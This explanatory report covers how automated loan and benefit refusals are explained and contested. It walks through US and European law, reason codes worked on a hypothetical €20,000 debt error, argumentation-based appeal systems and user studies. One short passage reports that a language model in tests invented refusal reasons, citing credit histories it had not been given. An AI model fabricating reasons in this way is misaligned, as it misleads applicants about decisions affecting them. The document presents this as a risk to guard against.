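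The official commentary on Regulation B says that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, and that a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against them. The lender can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". However, it must give the actual principal reasons, even if the applicant cannot see how they relate to repaying a loan.

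In the loan example, the lender could probably meet the legal requirement by citing "excessive obligations in relation to income", a reason on the government's sample form. The applicant would learn that debt mattered, but not that the file listed €20,000 of debt or that €17,500 would have been low enough. If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to name the agency that supplied the report, and the applicant can get a free copy and dispute mistakes. The applicant could then find a false debt in the agency's report, but not one that exists only in the lender's own records.

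The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, published two documents on how these duties apply to complex models. The first said that a lender cannot excuse not giving reasons by calling its technology "too complicated or opaque to understand", as the ABA Banking Journal (2022) reported. The second, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (CFPB, 2023), told lenders to use reasons from the sample form only if those reasons were accurate and specific. For example, if an algorithm refused someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be enough.

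Neither document is current guidance. The CFPB withdrew *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) on 12 May 2025 and has marked the later one as archived. Liput (2026) reports in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* that a new circular restated the duty on 5 May 2026, but the circular described is so similar to the withdrawn one that Liput may have confused the two. The Act and Regulation B still require specific reasons, and neither makes an exception for networks the lender does not understand.

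A more important change limits what people can do with the reasons. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the regulation stopped recognising *disparate impact* on 21 July 2026. Under that principle, a neutral rule can be unlawful because it disproportionately harms a protected group. Suppose the lender's double penalty on debt excluded far more Black applicants than White ones with equally good repayment prospects. "Debt" would still be an accurate reason, but the racial disparity alone would no longer be enough for a claim under the regulation.

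From 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado will have to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data it used to refuse them, and let them correct mistakes, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). An applicant with a false debt on file would find this more useful than another sentence about the reasons for the refusal.

The American system has one advantage over the GDPR's right of access. A refused applicant receives the reasons, or a notice of the right to them, without having to know that an algorithm was involved, whereas people have to ask for information under Article 15. PPC Land cites survey research by the Dutch regulator which found that nearly two in five Dutch residents did not know about the related right to human intervention.

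### Explanations that comply with the law but do not help

Górski uses the term "regulatory fiction" for legally required explanations that leave people no better off. An American notice that gives only the reason "excessive obligations in relation to income" is a good example, because a lender can send it to thousands of people without giving any of them much to dispute. Górski proposes instead a justification based on the facts and the applicable rules. This works well for a benefits agency, which has to apply rules that entitle people to payments. It is harder to demand from a lender, because nobody has a legal right to a loan and the lender may have only its own rules to cite.

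In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) reviewed several areas of European and German law, including data protection and product liability. They concluded that each area requires explanations with different properties. Current methods do not fully meet these requirements, they found, mainly because the explanations may be incorrect and do not reliably indicate how confident one can be in them.

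The Vienna case makes correctness more important, because a company has to describe the principles it actually applied. A LIME formula that only approximates the network might not meet this requirement. The criticism applies more to the "principal reasons" that American law requires than to counterfactuals, which a lender can check by running its network again.

Freiesleben and colleagues read European law more ambitiously, arguing that people with a right to contest a decision may also be entitled to evidence that it was wrong, such as disagreement among equally good models. The Court of Justice gives this view some support by linking the explanation to the right to contest. But a lender could reply that it has to explain only the procedure it applied, which didn't use the other models. The proposal to let applicants query the network themselves fits the judgment better, because the Court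 accepted that information about how different data would change the result can be meaningful.

Another point against the critics is that European law does not rely on explanations alone. The GDPR also gives people rights to correct their data and claim compensation, and the explanation is supposed to help them use those rights. Courts have also rejected empty explanations. An Austrian court rejected Dun & Bradstreet's "equal weighting" explanation in 2019, and a German court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual score calculations in November 2025, PPC Land reports.

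"Regulatory fiction" therefore describes how slowly people obtain their rights more fairly than it describes the rights themselves. Someone who needs a loan this month cannot wait five years for a court to rule that the lender's letter was inadequate. Regulators could reduce the delay by checking a sample of refusal letters against the lender's files and network each year, without waiting for complaints.

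## How systems that join explanation to redress are built

A regulator can compare a refusal letter with the lender's files only if the lender kept the right files when it made the decision. A system that joins explanation to redress therefore has to start working before anyone complains. It needs seven parts: a record of the decision, a notice, reasons, a way to correct data and test alternatives, a reviewer who can reverse the decision, a way to pass corrections on, and a log of successful challenges that the deployer uses to find other people with the same problem.

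Stewart lists five points at which a challenge can fail. The person may not know why the decision went against them, or may get an explanation they cannot check. They may have evidence but nowhere to take it, or face a reviewer who has no clear standards. They may also win and see nothing change. Any one of these is enough to make a challenge fail, so a lender achieves little by perfecting its explanations if nobody there can reverse a refusal. In about three-quarters of the 168 legal cases Stewart studied, the main obstacle was lack of access to evidence, although this may reflect which disputes reach a court more than how often each failure occurs.

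### The record

Suppose the lender refuses the loan on 20 March. The applicant repaid €8,000 on 3 March, but that day's payment file failed to load, so the lender's system still shows a debt of €20,000. A good record of the decision would look like this:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Income | €30,000, from payslips the applicant uploaded on 18 March |
| Debt | €20,000, from the lender's payment records as of 2 March |
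| Model | Version 14 of the network, with a stored copy |
| Threshold | Probability of 0.5, which the head of lending set in January |
| Output | Score −0.5, probability 0.38 |
| Comparison used for the reasons | An approved applicant with an income of €40,000 and debt of €12,000 |
| Staff involved | None before the refusal |

With this record, an outsider can rerun the decision and get −0.5 again. The date next to the debt is especially useful because it shows that the figure is older than the repayment.

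The record fails if the lender keeps the inputs but not the model, because after the next retraining a reviewer would be checking the old refusal against a different network. It also fails if an employee corrects the debt by typing €12,000 over €20,000. The file would then show a score of −0.5 beside a debt that should have produced 1.1, and nobody could tell why. In *Contestable Agents for Data Governance*, Akhtar and Freeman (2026) design records for industrial sensor data and require an append-only history, in which staff can add a correction but cannot delete the original entry. They also want a named person to answer for the threshold that determines how closely staff examine a case. The same requirement makes equal sense for the threshold that determines who gets a loan.

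Open Provenance has a working demonstration of such a record for an imaginary lender. The applicant can click on a question, such as where the data came from, and see the source of each file and when a credit agency supplied it. The answers include the values from outside agencies, such as the number of open credit lines, so the applicant can check them. However, seven items, including the address and job title, appear in both the list of data the lender considered and the list it excluded. An applicant who suspected that their address had counted against them could not tell from these lists whether the lender had considered it. Even a detailed record can produce a confusing answer, so the answers should be tested on people before they are used.

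Organisations may also decide that keeping no records is safer. *Judicial review of algorithmic administrative systems*, which concerns public authorities, proposes that courts respond to missing logs by ordering disclosure, requiring an audit trail in future, or drawing an adverse inference, which means assuming that the missing evidence would have hurt the authority's case. It also proposes telling claimants the main grounds for the decision and any data problems that affected them, and giving the technical documentation, under protection, to the court and its experts. In the loan case, this would mean showing the applicant the €20,000 and an expert the weights.

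### The notice

The notice tells the applicant part of what is in the record. It has to state the decision, the network's role, the data and the reasons, and make clear whom to contact and by when. A notice that does not arrive fails completely, as happened when the Australian government wrote to Deanna Amato's old address.

The most detailed official advice on its contents comes from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, which wrote guidance on explaining AI decisions with the Alan Turing Institute, the country's national institute for data science and AI. The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* distinguishes six types of explanation. For the refused loan, they might contain the following:

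| Type | Possible content for this loan |
|---|---|
| Rationale | Debt was the main reason for the refusal, followed by income |
| Responsibility | Which team reviews refusals, how to reach it and how long it takes |
| Data | Income of €30,000 from payslips; debt of €20,000 from payment records as of 2 March |
| Fairness | How the lender tests for bias, and whether it treated similar applicants alike |
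| Safety and performance | How accurately the network predicts repayment, and how the lender monitors it |
| Impact | How the lender assesses the effects of refusals on applicants and on society |

Each type of explanation can cover the process (how the organisation built and governs the system) or the outcome (what happened in one case). The ICO links several types directly to challenging a decision. Someone who knows the rationale can argue that the reasoning is flawed, and someone who knows the data can point out that a figure is wrong or something relevant is missing. The responsibility explanation should also cover what the reviewer will take into account and how they will present their decision.

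This list is better than most because it includes the people as well as the model. Its weakness is that organisations need not give everyone all six types. A lender could send an applicant a page about its fairness testing and leave out the applicant's own data, the only item on the list that would expose the false debt.

The guidance has also yet to be updated. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with new Articles 22A to 22D from 5 February 2026, according to *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox, 2026). The ICO describes the change as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" (Inside Privacy, *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, 2026). British organisations may therefore automate more decisions, and people depend more on being able to challenge them.

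The ICO began consulting on new guidance about automated decisions on 31 March 2026. The ICO (2026) wrote the draft mainly for data protection officers, compliance staff and technical leads, and plans to update its guidance for the public later. It must also prepare a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms* (2026) expected the code by the end of the year. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming on 13 November. The six types remain a sensible checklist in the meantime, but a lender should not assume that following them satisfies the new law.

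### Reason codes

A *reason code* is a standard phrase, such as "debt too high", that a lender assigns to a feature in advance. The lender's software compares the refused applicant with an approved one and calculates how much each feature contributed to the difference. It then ranks the features and looks up their phrases.

The approved applicant in the record earns €40,000 and owes €12,000, so x1 = 4 and x2 = 1.2:

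h1 = 4 − 1.2 = 2.8

h2 = 1.2 − 1 = 0.2

z = 2.8 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 2.1

The refused applicant scored −0.5, which leaves a gap of 2.6. Lowering the income from €40,000 to €30,000 reduces the score from 2.1 to 1.1, so income accounts for 1.0 of the gap. Raising the debt from €12,000 to €20,000 then reduces the score to −0.5, so debt accounts for the other 1.6. Reversing the order of the changes gives the same two amounts. The letter therefore lists "debt too high" as the main reason and "income too low" as the second.

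The software has made no mistake, but the applicant actually owes €12,000, the same as the approved applicant. With the correct figure, debt would account for none of the gap. The whole 1.6 comes from the lender's error, which has become the main reason for the refusal.

The applicant cannot tell from the phrase "debt too high" that the lender's record is wrong. They know they owe €12,000, so they will probably conclude that this lender considers €12,000 too much, and try another. If the letter reads "debt too high: our records show €20,000", they will see the error at once. Reason codes should therefore always include the recorded value.

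Australian administrative law offers a good model for this. Lyons and colleagues explain that someone entitled to appeal against a government decision there can request a *statement of reasons*, which must contain the findings on important questions of fact, the evidence for those findings, and the reasons for the decision. "Debt too high" is only a reason. The €20,000 is the finding of fact, and the payment records as of 2 March are the evidence. Lyons and colleagues doubt that an algorithmic system can easily produce a full statement, and they are probably right about the reasoning. But the facts and evidence are already in the record, so a lender could print them on every letter.

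Reason codes can also mislead when they list related features separately. Suppose the network took four kinds of debt as separate inputs, and each contributed 0.4 to the gap. Income, at 1.0, would now top the list, although total debt would still contribute 1.6. A lender should add up the contributions of related features before ranking them.

Some features have no readable name. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy*, give an example from a system that identifies police officers at risk of misconduct. A senior officer would understand "a high number of investigations in the last 15 years" but not "positive first principal component of arrest data". Rewording a reason code can't make a feature like that understandable, so developers should consider reason codes when they choose the features.

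### Correcting data and testing alternatives

The applicant sends a bank statement that shows the repayment. The lender adds the new figure to the record and reruns version 14 of the network with the same threshold, and the refusal becomes an approval.

If applicants can first test how a different figure would affect the decision, they will know whether it is worth finding a document to support it. The Open Provenance demonstration includes such a test, which reruns the application with a different answer about whether the applicant owns a home, has a mortgage or rents. This would help a tenant who suspects that renting counted against them, but not someone whose record shows a false debt, because applicants can change only the housing answer. They should be able to test any entry they can dispute, within whatever limit the lender sets to protect its neural network from being copied.

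The most common design mistake is probably a correction form that isn't linked to past decisions. For example, an employee at a lender corrects an applicant's debt figure and the applicant gets a confirmation, but the refusal stands until the applicant thinks to ask about it. The lender can avoid this by treating every accepted correction as a request to review any decision that used the old figure.

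### A reviewer who can reverse the decision

The reviewer receives the original record, the corrected data and any facts the network was not given, such as ten years of rent paid on time. The reviewer then makes a decision, gives reasons for it and, if they reverse the refusal, records what went wrong.

A review has little value if the reviewer approves whatever the system produced. Akhtar and Freeman point out that a one-click approval shows that a person agreed but not what they checked. Their design records each action the reviewer takes, and whether they accepted, rejected, changed or added an argument. A lender could similarly require reviewers to note which documents they opened and which entries they compared. This makes a careless review easier to detect, though a reviewer can still tick boxes without reading.

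The ICO guidance recommends that the review include someone who implemented the original decision using the system's output. That person knows how the lender used the score but also has a reason to defend the decision. It seems better for them to answer questions and for a colleague to decide the review.

Reviewers also need standards, or the result will depend on who reads the appeal. Stewart recommends publishing them, along with precedents. The lender could promise to reverse any refusal if a verified correction brings the score above the threshold, which would settle this applicant's case without argument. It is harder to set a standard for new facts such as rent. For these, a few published examples of successful and unsuccessful appeals would help more than a general promise to consider all the circumstances.

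### Passing the correction on and finding the others

The lender can pass the correction on to credit bureaus and others only if it has recorded everyone who received the old figure. It sends each of them the corrected figure and waits for confirmation that they have changed their files. Stewart gives the example of a bureau that acknowledges an error but does not update the record. A correction can also disappear when an old file is loaded again and overwrites it, so the lender should check the entry after the next routine update.

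The last part is the log of successful challenges. Each entry needs to record the cause of the error in a form a computer can search, so that other people affected by the same error can be found. "Payment file of 3 March missing" makes this possible, but "approved on appeal" or "gesture of goodwill" does not.

Suppose the lender finds 2,000 decisions that relied on payment records as of 2 March, although the customers had made payments since. In 150 of them, the missing payments changed the debt by more than a trivial amount. The lender had approved 110 of these applications and refused 40. It reruns all 150 with the correct debts and the version of the network that originally assessed them, and 25 of the refusals become approvals. The lender offers those 25 people the loans and compensates them for the delay. It also checks whether any of the 110 approved applicants are paying a higher interest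 rate because of the incorrect debt, which it would miss if it reviewed only refusals.

The response to a mistake should depend on its cause. *Judicial review of algorithmic administrative systems* suggests cancelling or reconsidering the decision when the mistake is individual, such as a wrong input, and ordering a redesign or temporarily stopping use of the system when a criterion or threshold is unlawful. If reviewers keep reversing refusals because the network counts debt above €10,000 twice, correcting individual records won't solve the problem. The log should therefore also alert someone with the authority to change the network.

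### Systems that weigh arguments

Some researchers want the system itself to be used in disputes over decisions. One example is Algocate, an interactive tool by Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer. According to Freiesleben and colleagues, it uses norms, or rules about how the organisation ought to decide, to generate evidence for and against a decision. A loan applicant might cite a norm that people who have just repaid a large part of their debt deserve a loan, and the lender might answer with a norm about income.

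This lets an appeal address whether the decision was justified, which a counterfactual does not do. Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, similarly argue that people can accept such systems only if the decisions seem justified to those who receive them. However, as Freiesleben and colleagues point out, Algocate needs a complete logical statement of the organisation's norms and a ranking of how strong each argument is. A benefits agency with a detailed rulebook might be able to provide these, but a lender that trained a network because it could not write down its rules probably could not. Algocate seems to have remained a research tool.

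Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024) say in *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* that a contestable system needs a model, a method of explaining it, a method of redress and a way to interact with the person, who needs grounds for the challenge. In their example, a lender's rules refuse anyone with a career break. An applicant who is told only that the break counted against them can reply that their employer encouraged them to take it for training. An applicant who took parental leave and is told the rule can object that the rule itself is biased. Redress here means that the system revises the rule to allow exceptions, so compensation for the original refusal would have to come from elsewhere.

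Computational argumentation represents such a dispute as a network of claims that support or attack one another. Each claim has a starting strength between 0 and 1. Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2025), in *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation*, give several formulas for combining them, including one called DF-QuAD. Suppose "approve the loan" starts at 0.5. "The applicant's income is steady" supports it with a strength of 0.4, and "the debt is too high" attacks it with a strength of 0.6. DF-QuAD first compares the two sides:

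balance = (1 − 0.6) − (1 − 0.4) = −0.2

A negative balance reduces the starting strength by the same proportion, so a balance of −0.2 lowers a starting strength of 0.5 to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4. If approval requires at least 0.5, the system refuses.

The applicant now adds a claim with a strength of 0.9, that a bank statement shows a repayment of €8,000. It attacks the claim about debt, whose strength falls to 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.06. The system recalculates:

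balance = (1 − 0.06) − (1 − 0.4) = 0.34

A positive balance moves approval that share of the way from 0.5 to 1, giving 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.34 = 0.67. Everyone can see which claim changed the result, and the applicant can attack one claim without understanding the rest.

The applicant could instead accept the debt figure and dispute how much it matters. If the attack from debt counted only half as much, its strength would be 0.3, the balance 0.1 and the final result 0.55. Yin and colleagues developed an algorithm for this kind of challenge. It starts from the result somebody wants, measures how sensitive the outcome is to each weight, and adjusts the weights step by step until the outcome matches. They tested it on artificial networks that imitate recommendation systems and simple neural networks.

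This is right for film recommendations, because the user's taste is the standard. In a loan dispute, finding weights that produce an approval does not show that those weights are right, and a lender could use the same algorithm to find weights that support a refusal. The numbers in the example above have the same problem, because someone has to decide that a bank statement is worth 0.9 and the calculation cannot show whether that value is right.

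Yin and colleagues also mention that some neural networks can count as argument networks, with the units as arguments and the weights as the strength of support or attack. In the loan example, h2 would be an argument against approval. Unless somebody can translate that argument into a claim, such as "debt above €10,000 should count twice", it is another technical explanation and doesn't help the applicant.

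### Showing what people did with earlier outputs

Upol Ehsan's idea of *social transparency* adds information about people rather than the model. As *Explainable AI Reloaded* (2024) describes it, each output comes with notes on who did what with it, when and why. The paper's example is a sales team whose bid fails, although the AI model was accurate and its workings were visible, because the technical explanation left out what was happening in the organisation.

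At the lender, an employee about to confirm a refusal might see this note beside the debt figure: "9 April, reviewer in the appeals team: reversed a similar refusal because a repayment was missing." The employee would then check the repayments before sending the letter. The lender needs no access to the network's inner workings to do this, and the notes show the log of successful challenges to the people who can prevent the next mistake. The notes could also spread bad habits if staff copy a colleague's decision without asking whether the reason applies. The lender would also have to remove details that identify other applicants.

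The notes are mainly for the deployer's staff, so applicants would usually benefit indirectly. But an applicant who appeals could ask whether reviewers had reversed similar refusals, and why.

Posner reports that several Fortune 500 companies stress-test their generative AI tools with a related method from Ehsan's work, in which they identify a system's likely breakdowns and plan around them. This shows that companies find the method useful for testing, but it doesn't show whether anyone has won an appeal because of it.

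### What happens in practice

There is much less evidence about live systems than literature on designing them. In March 2026 the ICO published findings from its work with more than 30 employers that use automated tools in recruitment. According to Mondaq's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations* (2026), employers often relied on the tools without effective human oversight and did not consistently ensure that candidates could challenge the results. Many also failed to give candidates clear information. The missing parts are the simplest ones, a notice and a reviewer, and employers can provide both without computational argumentation.

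Figures on how many people appeal against automated lending or hiring decisions, and how many succeed, are hard to find. Stewart's legal cases are no substitute, because most refused applicants never reach a lawyer or regulator.

Even a published reversal rate can mislead, because the people who appeal may not be typical of those refused. Suppose a lender refuses 10,000 people, 200 appeal and 100 win. The 50 per cent reversal rate might mean that half of all refusals are wrong, or that only people with excellent evidence appeal. The lender could find out by having reviewers check a random sample of, say, 300 unchallenged refusals. If they would have reversed 15, about 5 per cent of unchallenged refusals, or roughly 490, are probably wrong. The lender could publish this estimate, which would be far more informative than the 50 per cent, along with the causes of the reversals.

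An applicant who gets no answer from the lender may get none from the regulator either, so external complaints are not a dependable replacement for internal review. In June 2026 the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, was threatened with legal action for allegedly ignoring thousands of complaints, according to Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026). Critics compared its new way of sorting complaints to a "digital bin".

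The people with the most at stake may find the process hardest to use. Harvard CRCS's *Contestability on the Margins* concerns housing assistance, which is hard to navigate even before an agency adds an algorithm. The researchers point out that policy documents recommend contestability without much detail, and that designers could learn from how people contest decisions made without algorithms. For the lender, this would mean accepting appeals by telephone and through an adviser as well as online.

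### When a language model writes the letter or handles the appeal

A language model can turn reason codes into a clear letter in whatever language the applicant reads best. But it may also invent reasons, like the model in Agarwal and colleagues' tests that cited credit histories it had not been given.

The lender can reduce this risk by not letting the language model choose the reasons. Ordinary software selects the reason codes and recorded values, the language model rewrites them as a letter, and a program checks that every figure and reason in the letter matches the record. If the draft contains "missed payments" and the record doesn't, the program blocks the letter. The program cannot judge tone or emphasis, so somebody still has to read a sample of the letters to catch any that are accurate but discourage people from appealing.

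In an appeal, a language model can read the bank statement, find the repayment and request a missing page. Akhtar and Freeman's system, which classifies data from heating and air-conditioning equipment, goes further by using several models. Each model examines a different kind of evidence and submits arguments with sources. An employee can accept, reject, change or add arguments before anything takes effect. A formula then picks the option with the strongest arguments, and an auditor can repeat that calculation from the stored record without running the models again. This would be valuable in lending, because language models may give a different answer when run again.

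The scoring needs work before anyone applies it to people. In the published software, the model that writes an argument also rates it. The formula then compresses the ratings, so a single argument on its own has a strength of 0.50 if rated 0 and 0.73 if rated 1. The number of arguments therefore matters more than their quality. Suppose one argument rated 1 supports the applicant and three arguments rated 0 oppose them. After the arguments have affected one another, the totals are about 0.63 for the applicant and 1.60 against, so the applicant's side loses.

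Akhtar and Freeman acknowledge that strengths behave this way and that their ratings are only illustrative. They propose discarding arguments whose sources do not apply to the case and having someone other than the author rate the rest. An appeal would need both changes, because language models can produce any number of weak arguments for either side.

Letting a language model reject appeals is riskier still. The applicant would be asking one automated system to correct another, and both might rely on the same false record. A lender could let the model reverse a refusal when it has verified a document and the corrected score passes the threshold. A mistake would then cost the lender money rather than deprive the applicant of a loan they should have had. An employee with the power to overrule both systems would decide every other appeal.

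## What tests with people have found

A lender that has built a good appeals process still has to find out whether its letters help the people who receive them. Suppose the applicant who really owes €12,000 reads in the refusal letter that a debt of €17,500 would have been low enough. The letter could help in four ways:

- *Understanding.* The applicant realises that debt was the main reason.
- *Feeling fairly treated.* The applicant thinks the lender has been open with them.
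- *Choosing a good next step.* The applicant sends proof of the repayment instead of looking for a better-paid job.
- *Reversal.* The lender corrects the debt and approves the loan.

People can get some of these benefits without the others. A lender might reject someone because of a false debt on their file and give only the reason "debt too high" in its letter. The applicant might understand the letter, think it polite and apply to another lender, while the error stays on file.

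The studies below mostly measured whether people felt fairly treated. They measured understanding by asking people whether they understood, and they asked whether an explanation would help people work out what to do next. None of them followed someone who had received a wrong decision until the decision was reversed.

One reason may be that researchers have given little thought to what people do after reading an explanation. Mansi and Riedl (2023), in *Why Don't You Do Something About It?*, reviewed earlier surveys of the field and matched the information in explanations to the actions it could lead to. They found only six actions outside the system, such as asking another person for help or giving up using the system. No more than two papers mentioned information about who is responsible for a model, although an applicant needs to know who can correct a mistake.

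### What people want explanations for

Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, showed people in Britain fictional automated decisions that had gone against someone, such as a refused loan, a frozen bank account or an expensive car insurance quote. They tested four styles of explanation, all in plain text. For the refused loan in the running example, the styles might look like this:

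| Style | Example |
|---|---|
| Input influence | Debt −2, income −1 |
| Sensitivity | With a debt of €17,500 or less, we would have approved the loan |
| Case-based | A previous customer with a similar income and debt did not repay |
| Demographic | We refuse 30 per cent of applicants in your age group |

In a laboratory study, 19 people each talked through 15 cases. Several wanted explanations to guide what a person did next. One said that a statistic about how many women had their accounts frozen contained "no information you can do anything with". Another approved of a bank's decision to refuse a loan because the bank had explained that a higher income or a smaller loan would have been enough.

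This second comment is a good argument for telling people about recourse, but also gives some support to Sullivan and Kasirzadeh's worry that such advice hides the reasons for a decision. The participant called the refusal fair because it came with alternatives, without any evidence that the bank's rule was sound. By contrast, feature scores led one participant to question the rule and object that "minus 7" for existing debts was out of proportion.

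Binns and colleagues then ran two experiments online. In the first, they divided 325 people into five groups, and each group saw 12 cases with a single style of explanation or with none. Differences between the cases obscured any effect of style on how just people thought the decisions were. In the second, 65 people saw one person's application rejected by four companies, each of which explained its decision in a different style. This time, the style did affect how just people thought the decisions were.

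The larger experiment is closer to real life, because a real applicant usually gets one letter in one style. So a lender that replaces feature scores with counterfactuals should not expect applicants to feel much more fairly treated. The lender may still have good reason to make the change, because the experiment did not test whether people could act on the explanations.

*A cold, technical decision-maker* (Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues, 2020) reports on five workshops with 60 people in Finland, Germany, Britain and the United States. The participants discussed hypothetical systems for tasks such as credit scoring and screening job applicants. Some systems were more accurate, while others offered more explanation, oversight or opportunity to appeal. Participants wanted explanations to help them spot mistakes, prepare an appeal or do better next time, and also as a sign of respect.

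Participants did not always want an explanation. Some thought a fine for running a red light needed none. One American participant did not expect to understand an explanation, and preferred the most accurate system as long as they could appeal and discuss the result with someone. Participants also valued what Woodruff and colleagues call *negotiability*, the possibility of going beyond the formal criteria and working flexibly around the system. A reviewer with real authority can offer that flexibility in a way that a better explanation letter cannot.

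Other research from this period examined whether technical training changes how people react to explanations. *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020) reported signs that people familiar with computing differed from others in their confidence and in how understandable they found explanations. Upol Ehsan and colleagues followed this up in *The Who in XAI* and found that people with and without a background in AI both placed unwarranted faith in numbers, though for different reasons. A lender should therefore test its letters on people outside its technical team and be wary if applicants find a list of precise scores convincing, because the precision alone may be persuading them.

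### Whether explanations make decisions seem fairer

*Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023) separated the effect of an explanation from the effect of being able to appeal, using a larger set of comparisons than the British experiments five years earlier. The researchers gave 267 people a description of a fictional loan process. The descriptions varied in whether the lender explained its decisions, whether a human checked for mistakes and whether applicants could contest the result. Some people read about a loan for a holiday, others about a loan for a home.

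Yurrita and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to think a lender informed applicants fairly, and that the right to contest a decision made the procedure seem fairer. Both perceptions contributed to how fair people thought the process was overall. They found no evidence that human oversight or the size of the stakes affected either perception.

These results suggest that explanations and appeals contribute in different ways to people's sense of being treated fairly. But even with a formal right to appeal, people could still give low ratings to the voice and influence it offered. Earlier work by Vaccaro and colleagues had found that none of its appeal designs improved perceptions of fairness.

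Some participants thought that human oversight could make the process less consistent and more biased. However, a reviewer's main purpose is to find mistakes such as the false debt, and a survey of perceptions cannot measure how many a reviewer would find.

People's expectations may also affect which explanations they find appropriate. *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021) describes an experiment in which people judged explanations of how an AI system had classified texts. They found it appropriate to explain why the system had produced an output when they had expected that output, but when it surprised them, they found neither this nor a counterfactual appropriate. Classifying texts is very different from refusing loans, but a loan applicant who expected approval would also be surprised by a refusal, and may first want to know whether the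 lender has the right file.

### Rating how actionable an explanation is

Researchers often call an explanation "actionable" because they themselves can see how to act on it. In *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI*, Singh, Miller and colleagues (2024) designed a questionnaire to replace this guesswork. They define an explanation as actionable if people can use it to identify actions that would change the decision. They gathered 22 questions based on questionnaires from other fields, including one for assessing patient education materials, and narrowed them to seven statements for people to rate.

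They tested the questionnaire on counterfactuals, prototypes and directives, three kinds of explanation they expected to differ. A *prototype* describes a typical case, such as an approved applicant who earns €40,000 and owes €10,000. A *directive* recommends specific actions, such as paying off €210 a month for a year and then reapplying.

The participants were 165 Americans recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. About half saw the explanations in pairs and chose the more "actionable" one of each pair, without being told what the word meant. They preferred directives to counterfactuals and counterfactuals to prototypes. The rest rated the explanations using the seven statements. Some raters imagined applying for a loan, and others imagined supervising an employee who, according to a model, was likely or unlikely to resign. The table shows the statistically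 significant differences.

| Statement about the information | Loan applicants | Supervisors |
|---|---|---|
| It is clear and easy to understand | Directive and counterfactual above prototype | Directive and counterfactual above prototype |
| It helps me understand the reasons for the decision | Directive above both others | Directive and counterfactual above prototype |
| It is relevant to my personal circumstances | Directive and counterfactual above prototype | None |
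| It is socially appropriate | Directive and counterfactual above prototype | None |
| It lets me identify and correct misunderstandings of my situation | Directive above prototype | Directive and counterfactual above prototype |
| It lets me identify at least one feasible action | Directive above prototype | Directive and counterfactual above prototype |
| It lets me break an action into explicit steps | Directive above both others | Directive above both others |

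Singh and colleagues take the agreement between the two halves of the study as evidence that the questionnaire works. It distinguishes directives clearly from prototypes but less well from counterfactuals. Directives and counterfactuals differed on two statements for loan applicants and one for supervisors, although people who compared them directly preferred directives. Explicit steps may account for much of that preference. A lender using the questionnaire should look at each statement separately, as the researchers do, because an average could hide a lack of usable steps in a very clear letter.

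The results also depended on the rater's role. Supervisors rated the explanations about equally for personal relevance, probably because any advice concerned somebody else's life. Singh and colleagues warn against comparing the two sets of ratings directly, because the settings differed in other ways, and suggest adapting the questionnaire to each field.

Its main limitation is that it measures whether people think they could act, not whether they actually could. A letter with clear steps for taking the €3,000 course might have scored very well, even though the extra debt led to a second refusal. Testing whether highly rated advice is good would require checking what people did and how the lender responded.

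Only the statement about misunderstandings concerns mistakes by the deployer, and loan applicants did not rate counterfactuals significantly higher than prototypes on it. This fits Huang and Grote's argument that a counterfactual does not reliably reveal wrong data, though the participants gave opinions rather than searching a file for errors.

### What people say they need to contest a decision

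Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, asked people about challenging a decision rather than improving their chances next time. They interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes for short stays. Each participant read a letter in which their own city accused them of renting out their home illegally. The letter, a first warning, mentioned a possible penalty of up to €21,750 and the use of an AI system.

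The interviewers then showed them information about the system, which they based on one that Amsterdam had designed but not put into use by January 2024. The information included a list of feature scores, such as +3.87 for the street code, +2.5 for whether the report was anonymous and +0.63 for floor area.

All the participants first wanted to know why the system had flagged them, and the scores did not give them a reason they could use. "Tell me the things I have actually missed," one said. "Don't give me these numbers." This participant wanted a justification that included the rule they had supposedly broken and the evidence for it. The comment shows that not everyone finds numbers persuasive, at least when they come with an accusation.

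Whether people wanted to know more about the system depended partly on what they could prove. Participants who imagined they had broken the rules would accept the warning if the city showed them evidence. Someone with a licence could send a copy. But a person who had never rented out the property would have to prove that no rental had taken place, and this was the only situation in which some participants began to question the system itself.

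Knowledge of AI also mattered, which supports the earlier findings about technical background. Participants who knew little about AI were mostly uninterested in how the system worked, because they did not know what they would do with the information. Those with experience of AI fairness wanted details of the model and its development, and could use them to challenge the choice of features or the model's robustness. The argument against technical explanations therefore holds for most of these participants but not all. People with this kind of experience could also advise those without it.

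Participants wanted several kinds of help:

- a human reviewer who would listen and try to find a solution
- an independent third party with legal and technical knowledge, who could ask questions for them
- contact with other people who had received the same letter

One participant would not have tried to discredit the system if they knew nobody else who had received a letter, but would have considered joining a group. Others thought a group could spot patterns in the system's mistakes, as the regulator did in the iTutorGroup case.

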